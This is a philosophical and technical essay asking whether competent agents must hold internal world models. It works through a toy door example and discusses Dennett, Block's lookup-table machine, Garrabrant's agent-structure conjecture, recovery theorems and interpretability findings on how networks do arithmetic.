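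Depending on the numbers stored in it, the Calculator can produce at most 56 different sets of answers. The List can produce 39,916,800, since for $n$ pushes it can switch at any of $n+1$ points, and the Table can produce all $2^{55}$ possible sets. The Calculator's answers agree with one another because of how it works. Nothing in the Table's design makes its answers agree, so they must agree because of its history, most likely because whoever filled it in knew the door or did the sums.

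However, the number of repairs is only a rough guide to causal structure. If the opening probability rises from 0.7 to 0.71, only the answer to question $(2, 1)$ changes, and each device needs just one repair. The count also depends on what one treats as a single item. An engineer could write the Table's 55 answers as one long binary number, so that any repair changes only one number, but each digit would still affect only one answer. A more reliable measure is how many answers change correctly when someone changes one small part.

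A part that every answer depends on can still be the wrong kind of common cause. If all 55 entries of the Table depend on one power supply, cutting the power removes every answer at once, just as deleting the Calculator's 0.7 would. But no adjustment to the power supply would make the Table right for a door that opens with probability 0.9. The nutrients in Davies's grid raise the same problem, which his condition about revision rules out. The Calculator's number meets this condition because changing it gives the right answers for a different door. Whether the number therefore represents the door's behaviour depends on the theory of representation one accepts.

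### Dennett's case for patterns

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent and working out what beliefs and goals it ought to have. He held that if this strategy predicts the system's behaviour reliably and over a wide range of circumstances, the system really has those beliefs, and that there is nothing more to having a belief. He therefore rejected the idea that having a belief requires a particular internal structure.

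Dennett's best-known illustration is a chess program, in a passage that Cummins quotes in full. The designer of one program complains that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helps predict the rival's play, because opponents can usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet the rival program contains nothing like the sentence "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerges from computations about other things.

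In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered the objection that the belief exists only in the mind of the designer who finds it useful. He held that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is more efficient than listing every point, whether or not anyone has found that description. He used the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. The rules don't mention gliders, small clusters that travel diagonally across the grid. But someone who knows about gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating the state of every cell, and would be right to say that gliders are there.

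The Table's answers have a real pattern in this sense, just as real as the Calculator's. Listing them takes 55 binary digits. Alternatively, one can state the rule that the device answers as well as possible for a certain door, then use six digits to specify which of the 56 sets of answers it gives. For 55 answers the saving is modest, because stating the rule also takes some space. But a table for up to 1,000 pushes would have 500,500 entries, and the rule would take no more space to state. The description would also let someone predict entries they hadn't yet checked.

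Ordinary practice also favours Dennett. People attributed beliefs to one another successfully for thousands of years without knowing how brains work. If surgeons discovered that a woman's knowledge of her home town was in one region of her brain and that her brother's was scattered across his, no one would conclude that only she knew the way to the station. People also believe countless things they have never considered, such as that teapots don't grow on trees, so it would be a mistake to require a stored sentence for every belief.

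This view gives the four-step argument its best chance. The theorem guarantees that a sufficiently competent agent's choices are close to those of a good planner with an accurate model. If a robust and predictive pattern is enough for belief, then the agent has roughly accurate beliefs about its environment, however it produces its choices. (A theorem about regulators has a similar observer-relative form, since it concerns how an observer can interpret them.)

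But Dennett's view supports a different conclusion from the argument's intended one. He attributes beliefs to whole systems, and he used the chess program to show that a belief need not be stored anywhere in particular. Someone who agrees with him can say that the Table believes the door opens about 70% of the time, but it would be a mistake to then look for the part of the Table that holds the belief.

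### Evidence that could divide the two sides

Asking the three devices the 55 questions again can't settle the disagreement between Dennett and those who, like Evans, care about the causes of behaviour, because all three will give the same answers. Opening them up might not settle it either, since Dennett can accept everything an engineer finds inside the Table and still maintain that the pattern in its answers is what matters.

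Changing the circumstances can be more informative, because it tests how robust the pattern is. Cummins describes several ways in which the chess program could come to move its queen early without storing the goal of doing so:

- The program considers its least valuable pieces first and moves on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. It values aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it gets to the queen too soon.
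- The program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights.
- The program executes an instruction to move the queen early, but has no representation of that instruction that it could reason about or revise.

These programs might play alike against strong opponents, but they would play differently in other conditions. Against a weak opponent who doesn't exploit the poor tactics, the program that tries to control the centre might not bring its queen out early. If an engineer reduced the weight on aggressive moves, the program that considers its pieces in order would probably stop bringing the queen out early, while the one with the direct instruction would keep doing so. Dennett can accept such results too. If the queen doesn't come out early against weak opponents, he can say that "it thinks it should get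 its queen out early" was never quite the right description of the pattern.

Speed and errors provide further evidence. Cummins compares an expert and a novice dealing with an appliance that won't start. The expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug", while the novice remembers that an unplugged appliance won't start and infers that the plug is worth checking. Both check the plug, but Cummins expects the novice to be slower and to make different kinds of mistakes. An observer who records only which action each of them takes would miss these differences.

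Cummins thinks that following a rule is not the same as believing it. On his view, a system knows or believes something only if it has a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and assess against evidence. The Calculator meets only part of this standard. It uses 0.7 in its calculations, but it would keep using 0.7 even if the door failed to open a hundred times in a row.

Even if both sides knew everything about the Table, including its history and how it would respond to any change, they could still disagree about whether it believes that the door opens 70% of the time. No further observation would help, because they would disagree only about how to use the word "believes". We can judge a use of the word by what it helps to explain. The pattern in a device's answers is enough to predict which target it will pick, but to predict what will happen when an engineer changes one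 stored item, we have to know which device it is. The choice is harder for Ned Block's imagined machine, which holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply, because its behaviour would be as rich as a person's.

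## Lookup tables

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent, because they process information differently. He was attacking a view based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first reworded the view to withstand the usual objections to behaviourism, so that it counted anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever people type as intelligent.

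Block's counterexample is a machine with a very long list. Two parties can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers who write out every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by asking themselves what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a random conversation from the list that begins with that sentence, and types the next sentence in it. After the judge's next message, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies make sense whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

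He extends the argument from conversation to action. An intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver only grids of black and white dots, and it could receive only finitely many sequences of these pictures in a given time. In principle, then, programmers could store a suitable movement for each sequence. A robot controlled by this table would act as intelligently as a person in every situation, using only storage and a search routine.

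### Objections to Block's machine

Block denies that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of every program belongs to its programmers. He says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do although their parents produced them. But if his list machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the list machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until someone finds out how he does it.

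Block argues that the machine is unintelligent because it processes information in the most elementary way, not because its replies are borrowed. In a footnote, he adds that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its list of replies.

The list would also have more entries than the universe has particles. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, discusses a rejoinder by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They hold that when Alan Turing claimed that a machine that does well in his test thinks, he meant this only of the actual world, where no such table could exist. This is a reasonable defence of the test as evidence of thought, but it doesn't defend the definition of intelligence that Block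 attacked.

Dennett suggested a different repair, counting sensible replies as intelligent only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his main point, since the new condition is about internal processing.

Feasibility matters less for the question of what a competent device contains, because the Table from the door example has only 55 entries and is small enough to build. It shows that competence at a small set of tasks doesn't require a stored model, but not what competence at a very large set requires, since a table for that could be too big to build.

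### The four claims applied to a table

Suppose a table holds the policy of an agent competent enough for the theorem of Richens and colleagues to apply. Block's machine relies on a time limit, but the theorem's goals have no deadline, so histories can be of any length and a complete table of them would be infinite. A finite table can do just as well if it has an entry for each combination of current state, goal and progress towards the goal. The device then has to keep track of its progress, which is slightly more than looking things up. An outsider extracting the world model can ignore this tracking, because the extraction procedure uses only the first action for each goal.

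The model can be recovered from such a table because the theorem, as Richens and colleagues emphasise, holds regardless of an agent's architecture or training.

Recovery can also need only a small part of the Table. Suppose someone keeps only the strip for ten pushes, which has ten answers. The switch at $r = 7$ still puts the door's opening probability between 0.645 and 0.741, so anyone who knows that the answers are right knows the probability to within about 0.06. A competent device could fill in the strip in only eleven ways, so the strip carries about as much information as one decimal digit.

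Richens and colleagues note that the proof of the theorem requires competence on only a small subset of goals, about as many as the maximum goal depth. A table could have the right entries for those goals and random entries everywhere else, and an outsider who knew which entries to trust would recover an equally good model. Recoverability is therefore weak evidence of general competence, and even weaker evidence of any particular internal structure.

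Whether the model is decodable depends on what counts as an internal state. Researchers usually fit probes to a network's activity while it processes an input. When the Table answers the question $(5, 3)$, the only active parts are the question, one entry and the answer "more than 3". These show that the probability is at least 0.686, but set no upper limit. For $(10, 0)$, the active entry shows only that the probability is at least about 0.07. A probe could still get a perfect score by always returning 0.7, so a fair test would need many tables, made for different doors. A probe that read only one entry at a time could not pass that test.

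Reading the whole table gives a different result. Of the Table's 55 entries, 39 are "more than", a fraction of 0.709. This fraction approximates the door's probability because the number of "more than" entries for $n$ pushes is the switching number, which is close to $n$ times the probability. For any door, dividing the number of "more than" entries for ten pushes by ten gives the probability to within 0.07. Counting is a linear function, so it easily meets Li and colleagues' standard of simplicity.

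A lookup table's entries are its answers, written down in advance. A decoder that reads all of them learns only what an outsider could learn by querying the table on every input. Showing that a world model can be decoded from the table therefore adds almost nothing to showing that it can be recovered from the table's answers. Li and colleagues guard against a similar triviality in networks by focusing mainly on what they call emergent world models, which no comparably simple function could read from the network's output.

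Whether the Table represents the door's behaviour depends on the criterion for representation. The entry for $(5, 3)$ could represent the fact that five pushes will probably produce more than three openings, but no entry represents the probability 0.7. A generous criterion might allow the whole table to represent 0.7, as a show of hands represents the size of a majority. The difference is that someone at a meeting counts the hands, while no part of the Table counts its entries.

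The Table does not use a model, even if reading all of it counts as access to an internal state. Each entry gives either a lower or an upper limit on the probability, so bounding it on both sides takes at least two entries. The Table uses only one entry for each answer. If someone erased the other 54 entries, its answer to $(5, 3)$ would be the same. By contrast, every answer the Calculator gives depends on the stored 0.7.

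### Where a table comes from

Getting even a 55-entry table right by accident would be remarkable. In 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a conjecture that takes this into account: if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. He suggested that agent-like architecture might mean having a world model and a goal, and searching for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. However, he mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the conjecture both true and useful.

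A giant lookup table is not an immediate counterexample to the conjecture. If an engineer makes the Table by running the Calculator on all 55 questions and writing down the answers, the planning is in the Table's history. If the engineer instead prints all $2^{55}$ possible tables and picks out the right one, something has to guide the choice, and Garrabrant would look for the architecture there. In the remaining case, the table is right by luck and nobody selected it. Garrabrant thought a probabilistic version of the conjecture might work, and such a version could exclude this case as too unlikely.

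A table filled in by trial is a harder case for the conjecture. For each question, someone could repeat the pushes many times, count how often each target came true, and write down the more frequent one. The question $(2, 1)$ would need about 10,000 rounds to distinguish the difference between 51% and 49% from chance, but most questions would need far fewer. No one would have to estimate the probability that a push opens the door, or predict anything from it.

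Garrabrant and other researchers discussed a similar case, the Sphex wasp, which responds the same way whenever it meets the same stimulus. Perhaps the search happened among its ancestors, with the world they lived in as the "model". Garrabrant wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution. But if the world can count as its own model, any process that learns from results has a world model, and we learn very little from the conjecture.

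Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with a weaker claim, which he considered almost trivial. If a system's actions make some outcome more likely than chance, and that outcome could have been specified in advance, then the system must have access to information about the world and about the effects of its actions. The information can come from experience or from reasoning about the current input, but it can also be built into the design, as in a bacterium or a giant lookup table. The choice of action can be built in too. Byrnes was sceptical that these ingredients have to be part of an "architecture", if that means obvious parts that someone probably put there on purpose. His claim is easier to defend than Garrabrant's, but it requires only that the information be present in some form, so 55 separate answers could satisfy it.

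McDermott argues that a table can inherit much more from the program that produced it. He imagines a program that thinks like Aunt Bertha and describes a mechanical way to turn it into a table. A compiler makes a separate branch for each possible input and works out in advance what the program would do there. If the program stores the name of Bertha's husband, Herb, the compiler writes "Herb" into every branch where the judge asks for it. Eventually the program no longer needs its stored knowledge. Since no step changes the program's behaviour, McDermott sees no plausible point at which it could lose its mental states. He thinks people dismiss the finished table because they focus on the trivial search routine and ignore the table as a whole.

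The same procedure turns the Calculator into the Table. Once the compiler has replaced the sum for one question with its result, the answer to that question no longer depends on the stored 0.7, though the other 54 answers still do. After 30 replacements, changing the stored number could affect at most 25 answers. After 55 it would affect none, and an engineer could delete it. McDermott is right that there is no sudden loss, but his transformations preserve only what the program does with its current knowledge, not what it would do if someone changed that knowledge. A consulted model can therefore disappear gradually while the policy stays the same.

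An identical table produced by tossing coins would work in the same way as the compiled one. Both would be equally decodable, and neither would use a model. Their origins might still affect what they represent, since on some theories a state needs the right kind of history to represent anything. Origin also matters to anyone who must rely on a table without checking all of it. If the first 54 entries are right, the last is almost certainly right too if the table came from the Calculator, but has only a 50% chance of being right if the table came from coin tosses.

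### When the environment changes

Suppose someone oils the door as before, raising its opening probability to 0.9, but nobody rewrites the Table. The worst of its twelve wrong answers is on $(9, 6)$, where it picks "at most 6". That target is now met only about 5% of the time, so the Table's failure rate rises from zero to about 0.94. An outsider who didn't know about the oil would still recover the old probability of about 0.7. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the environment never changes.

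The Calculator would make the same mistakes. But a table can respond to some changes, since it can have different entries for different histories. If its maker expected that someone might oil the door, the table could include a separate set of answers to use after the door has opened on nineteen of the last twenty pushes. It would then adapt without anyone rewriting it.

Block considers a similar problem for his machine, which would have nothing to say about the latest events in the Middle East. He replies that the programmers could simulate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years, or keep reprogramming the machine. Another critic's article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, Block's example doesn't show that internal processing matters in its own right.

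That reply can't distinguish the Table from the Calculator, because their answers are identical. It may not help with devices that adapt, either. A better Calculator could re-estimate the opening probability from the last twenty pushes before answering each question. There are about a million possible records of twenty pushes, and a table with 55 answers for each record could match this Calculator on every question, however often someone oiled the door.

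## Whether compact and general policies must have internal structure

A table needs about 58 million answers to match a Calculator that re-estimates the door's opening probability from the last 20 pushes. That table would fit on a phone. If the Calculator used the last 100 pushes instead, it would have to store only 80 more results, but the table would need about $7 \times 10^{31}$ answers, far more than all the world's computers could hold.

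This difference in growth suggests an argument that capable agents do have world models inside them. A table for broad competence would be too large to exist, so any real agent with that competence must compress it. The best way to compress a set of right answers is to use whatever makes them right, which for an agent is the dynamics of its environment. So a small and capable agent has a model of those dynamics inside it. This argument is better than the one that relies on the containment premise, because it starts from a fact about the agent's insides, their size.

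### Counting the goals

Ten pushes can produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different sequences of openings and failures. So far the door devices have only had to choose between "at most $r$ openings" and "more than $r$". A more general device could take any set of sequences and choose whether to aim for a sequence inside or outside it. There are $2^{1024}$ such sets, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. One number, 0.7, still describes the dynamics. With a small change, the Calculator can handle any of these sets by adding up the chances of the sequences in the set and checking whether the total exceeds one half.

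The same rapid growth happens in other environments. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth $n$ grows doubly exponentially, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with $n$.

A device can compress the door answers a great deal without storing the probability, 0.7. It can exploit one fact about the dynamics, which is that the order of openings and failures doesn't matter because the pushes are independent and alike. The right answer therefore depends only on how many sequences in the set have no openings, how many have one, and so on up to ten. These counts can combine in about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ ways. A table with one answer for each combination would take up 21 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold, and a device using it would be right about all $2^{1024}$ sets.

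Much shorter descriptions are possible. For each combination of counts, the right answer changes at no more than ten values of the opening probability, so all possible doors fall into at most $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ groups, with the same right answers for every door in a group. A group can be specified with 61 binary digits, and a short program can work out every answer from them. Those digits amount to a very precise value of the opening probability, as the argument predicts.

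However, being competent at most of the goals is easier than their number suggests. For most sets, the chance that the pushes produce a sequence in the set is close to one half. For about two-thirds of the sets, even the worse choice has a failure rate of no more than one eighth. An agent can deal with most of the others by following a simple rule, which is to aim for the set if it includes at least six of the eleven sequences in which at most one push fails. By a normal approximation, this rule agrees with the Calculator on about three-quarters of the sets, and its failure rate exceeds one eighth on only about 3%.

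The rule relies on the door opening more often than not, but it contains no probability. It fails badly on some sets. If a set leaves out six of the eleven sequences and includes everything else, the rule aims for the six, which together come up less than 10% of the time. The recovery theorem requires a low failure rate on every goal, so it doesn't cover this device. A test of average performance might not detect these failures.

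### Ruling out a table by its size

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculated how small a program has to be before it can't be a lookup table. The post is part of a debate about whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents. LessWrong's page on this question calls it the *Agent-Structure Problem*, and Garrabrant's conjecture also concerns it.

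Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and every output and searches through them. The program may compress its entries, as long as it can still tell them apart. Suppose it stores $N$ inputs and $N$ outputs, and entry $i$ appears $n_i$ times among them. The best code gives the most frequent entries the shortest codewords, and the table then takes up at least

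$$L = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{2N}{n_i}$$

binary digits. If no entry repeats, this comes to $2N \log_2 2N$. A program that computes the function has a fixed length however many inputs someone tries, so enough correct answers will rule out a table. One of Harwood's examples is a box that adds a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If the program in the box is 10,000 binary digits long, 502 correct answers with no repeated strings would show that it isn't a table.

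This bound doesn't apply to the Table from the door example, because its answers are in a fixed order and it doesn't have to store the questions. It needs only 55 digits, whereas a table that also stored the questions would need at least 476 by Harwood's formula. A reader of the post raised the similar case of a program that first converts its input into a position in the table. Harwood agreed that to rule out a table anywhere in the program, one would have to use the number of different outputs. The door devices have only two, so no number of questions would be enough to rule one out.

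Many programs combine calculation with lookup. To square the last digit of a number, a program could divide by ten, take the remainder, and find its square in a table with ten entries. Harwood counts this as really computing the function, because a program of fixed length gets every input right, and thinks the program captures something important about the function. The List also combines the two, since it looks up a switching number and then makes a comparison. A small program that gives many correct answers must contain something besides a table of those answers, but that addition might be as simple as taking a remainder. Another reader thought that which algorithm a black box uses matters much more for predicting what it will do than whether it uses a table.

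Size also comes up in philosophical debates about machines that seem to think. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) replaces this with a simpler room, where the man adds twenty ten-digit numbers. A book of all the answers would need $10^{200}$ entries. Levesque concludes that even this behaviour is too complex for anyone to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. The eleven-sequence rule is the kind of trick that Levesque (2014) objects to in *On Our Best Behaviour*, which argues that the science of AI should study intelligent behaviour itself and what it depends on, not a good semblance of it produced by tricks.

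The computer scientists Stuart Shieber and Scott Aaronson have made similar arguments about the Turing test, based on the impossible size of a table like Block's. Shieber compares the test to an interactive proof, in which unpredictable questions make it very unlikely that someone without the relevant ability will pass. In the door example, a device that stored the answers for a tiny share of the sets and guessed the rest would have about a one in a million chance of answering twenty random questions correctly. The eleven-sequence rule would do so about once in 300 attempts, so ruling out a decent rule of thumb takes more questions than ruling out a table.

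The recovery theorem supports the size argument less than it seems to, because recovering a transition probability takes answers to only about $n$ goals. Richens and colleagues tested their agents in an environment with at most 500 possible transitions. With 1,000 goals for each, a table would need at most half a million answers, or about 60 kilobytes. An agent could easily store a table that small, so the size argument applies only if the agent is also competent at the vast number of goals that the outsider never asks about.

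### Whether the shortest policy stores the dynamics

The size argument also assumes that the best compression of a competent policy is a model of the dynamics. The recovery theorem gives this some support. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$, and let $\pi$ be the competent policy with the shortest program. One fixed program, the outsider's procedure, turns $\pi$ into an approximate model $\hat{P}$. Another fixed program, a planner, turns any sufficiently accurate model $\tilde{P}$ into a competent policy. So

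$$K(\hat{P}) - c \;\le\; K(\pi) \;\le\; K(\tilde{P}) + c,$$

where $c$ covers the two fixed programs and a few numbers such as the depth of the goals. The shortest competent policy is therefore about as long as a description of the dynamics at a suitable level of precision.

But two things can have equally short descriptions, and short programs for converting one into the other, without being equally useful, as with 3233 and its prime factors. Real agents also aren't the shortest possible programs. A network with a billion parameters is far smaller than a table for the $2^{1024}$ door goals, but far larger than the 61 digits and short program that would be enough, so its size rules out the table and almost nothing else.

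A short program can also use a consequence of the dynamics without applying the dynamics. Suppose a device has to report where a token ends up on a ring of five squares after a long list of moves left and right. It could update the token's position after each move. Or it could subtract the number of left moves from the number of right moves, add the starting position and take the remainder after dividing by five. Both methods are short and always right, but the second never works out which squares the token passes through along the way.

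It also matters whether "compact" means a short program or a fast one. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed environments in which the two differ. The state includes a logical formula, a list of conditions on variables that can each be 0 or 1. On its first move, the agent can give up for a reward of one half. Otherwise, it sets the variables one at a time and gets a reward of 1 if their final values meet every condition and nothing if they don't.

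The dynamics are simple, since an action does little more than write down a 0 or a 1. But to make the best first move, the agent has to know whether any choice of values would meet all the conditions. Feng and Zhong prove that a fairly small circuit of fixed depth can compute the transitions and rewards, but that computing the optimal policy is NP-complete. An efficient method for computing it would therefore yield efficient methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. If standard conjectures are right, a simple neural network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units can't represent the optimal policy.

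There is nevertheless a short program for it, which stores the rules and tries every combination of values to see whether any works. This is planning with a model, so the example supports the size argument if "compact" means having a short program. With 100 variables, though, the program might have to try $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, before its first move, which is too slow for an agent that has to act quickly. The search is also unnecessary if the agent only has to be roughly competent, because it can earn at least half of the best achievable reward by giving up every time.

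Other results of this kind concern optimal value functions, which give the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible. Feng and Zhong cite a 2020 result by Dong and colleagues, who found environments in which a few straight-line pieces describe the dynamics but the optimal value function needs exponentially many. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves a similar result for circuits. In its simplest example, the state is a row of switches, each action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all of them are off. The agent can turn them all off only if the number that are on is even, and a circuit of fixed depth needs exponentially many gates to check whether it is.

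The agent can act optimally here without computing the value function. It can keep turning off any two switches that are on until fewer than two are left. If one is left, no other sequence of moves would have succeeded. A complicated value function is therefore weak evidence that the policy is complicated. Feng and Zhong also describe environments in which the dynamics and the optimal policy are simple and only the value function is hard.

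Zhu and colleagues also tested small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on five simulated robot tasks. The networks consistently approximated the transitions and rewards better than the values. The comparison did not include policies. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) remarks that progress in AI has shown fixed-depth circuits to be far more powerful than anyone would have expected, so theoretical limits on these circuits may matter less in practice than they seem to.

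A policy can also be far simpler than the dynamics. If the goal is to reach a certain state eventually, an agent that moves at random will succeed with probability 1 in any environment that the recovery theorem covers. The same one-line program is optimal whether the environment has 20 states or 20 million. Cifuentes suggests that the theorem's extension to agents that see only part of the state might fail if delays counted against the agent.

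Deadlines make random movement a worse policy, but they don't always require a full model. On a row of 1,000 positions, a random walk takes about a million steps to get from one end to the other, whereas an agent that always moves toward the goal takes about 1,000 if its steps never fail. To reach this single goal, the faster agent has to know which way to go, but not how likely a step is to succeed. Only an agent competent at many goals needs a policy that depends on those probabilities.

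### What trained networks learn

Training doesn't search for the shortest program, so the structure of a trained network is an empirical question. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113 (add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the rest right too.

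Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and activity and found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles on circles and add them by combining rotations. This algorithm formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and performance on new pairs jumped once those answers faded. A training penalty on large weights was important to this change. This is direct evidence that pressure towards compactness can replace memorised answers with an algorithm, at least in a small network with a simple task.

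However, the task doesn't determine the algorithm. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different method of modular addition. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas left most of a network at its random starting values and trained only the layers that convert symbols into internal activity and back. Such networks could still learn modular addition, so some of the structure that researchers find in a trained network may have been available before training.

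Large language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several of them answer simple problems, and found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. If one neuron favours answers between 150 and 159 and another favours answers that end in 8, only 158 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models combine many such heuristics rather than memorising the answers or following one general algorithm. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) instead think that similar models add by rotating numbers along a helix. Both could be right, since a neuron that responds to numbers with a certain last digit can be part of a system that represents numbers as positions on a circle.

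*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sceptical view on which language models approximate Block's machine, or at best have a wide range of heuristics based on shallow correlations. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) offers apparent support for this view. It tested rules that predict the next word from statistics about short strings of words. For a model trained on simple children's stories, the best set of rules matched 79% of the model's top predictions. But agreement between outputs is poor evidence about what produces them, since the Table and the Calculator agree on all their answers.

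*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict failure better for language models than for people. Chmess, a version of chess with slightly different rules, would be a good test. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects to describing language models as "just" look-up tables, partly because there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms. A language model that did badly at chmess could still have an accurate model of ordinary chess.

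*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, proposes a view between these. Its author suggests that a language model contains a huge number of short procedures (circuits) that share neurons and can build on one another's results, and that an equally quick mechanism picks which ones to use. The circuits have to be short because the network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces the next word. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. The direct evidence is thin. It is mostly the author's impression that language models try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a new one.

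Several readers accepted this picture but not the author's conclusions from it. One pointed out that shallow circuits, like logic gates, can be combined into almost any program, and another that a world model could be spread across many of them. Others noted that a language model can chain circuits together by writing out its reasoning, and can also draw on its own internal states from earlier in the text. The author conceded that long chains of reasoning might make the whole picture irrelevant. A shallow circuit also doesn't have to be crude. Nanda's network for modular addition had only one layer, as a reader correctly suspected, yet its algorithm worked on pairs of numbers it had never seen.

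### Turning a dial

Modular addition can also describe an environment, such as a dial with 113 positions where an action turns it forward by some number of clicks. If $a$ is the current position and $b$ the number of clicks, the next position is $a + b$ modulo 113. Nanda's network computes this, so it is a model of the dial's transitions, but it isn't an agent because it doesn't choose anything.

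An agent might have to turn the dial from any position $a$ to any target $c$ in a single move. It could plan by predicting where each possible turn would lead and choosing the one that leads to $c$. It could also calculate the right number of clicks directly, by subtracting $a$ from $c$ and taking the remainder on division by 113. Subtraction works for all 12,769 pairs of position and target, including any that the agent never met in training, and its program is much shorter than a table. Anyone who knew that the agent always succeeds could recover the dial's whole transition function from its choices, even though an agent that subtracts never predicts what a turn would do.

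This agent's size and generality are good evidence that it has some internal structure, but not evidence of whether it subtracts or plans. Anyone who thinks it plans needs another reason, such as evidence that its training favours search. Training on this task could easily favour subtraction, because subtraction takes one step, while a planner may have to check 113 turns.

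## When an internal state represents the world

Not all internal structure represents something. A bicycle's gears, for example, don't stand for anything outside the bicycle. Anyone who claims that part of a device represents the sticky door therefore needs a criterion for telling representations from other parts. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with people and animals in mind, and they yield different results for the door devices. The parts that might count as representations are the Calculator's stored 0.7, the List's switching numbers (such as 4 for five pushes) and a single Table entry (such as "more than 3" for the question $(5, 3)$).

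### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey treats representing as a job that a state does within a system, as pumping blood is a job that the heart does. Ward (2026) notes that Ramsey separates the question of what makes a state function as a representation from that of what it represents. Answering the first question requires showing that calling the state a representation explains something that calling it a cause does not. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

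Ramsey thinks that many scientists fail to meet it because they rely on what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists some of Ramsey's cases, including cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. The trap closes when an insect touches it, and adding that something in the plant represents the insect doesn't help us predict or explain anything more about the trap. Ramsey concludes that receptors are only links in a causal chain. He is more favourable to internal maps and models, which a system can use as stand-ins for whatever they resemble.

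### Carrying information

The most permissive criterion is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Under Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state of type $R$ carries information about, or indicates, a condition $C$ if the probability of $C$ given $R$ is one, provided certain background conditions hold. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ever ring it, but not if squirrels in the neighbourhood start ringing doorbells too.

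*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser version, common in machine learning, in which a state represents anything it statistically depends on. In its favour, researchers can measure this dependence without first deciding what the system is for, and a state that carried no information about the door would hardly help a device deal with it. But by this criterion a person's heart rate represents how excited she is, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Baker and colleagues don't reject the looser version, because they think different research projects need different concepts of representation.

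The information criterion also cannot account for error. Suppose a woman puts on prism glasses that reverse left and right, and she reaches to the left for a cup on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet her visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as before, because each position still produces a different state.

### Why error matters

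A representation can be wrong, because its meaning is a condition that the world can fail to meet. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If her internal state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "cat or crumpled paper" and she would have made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it, and that a causal theory has to consider what function a state serves within the larger system.

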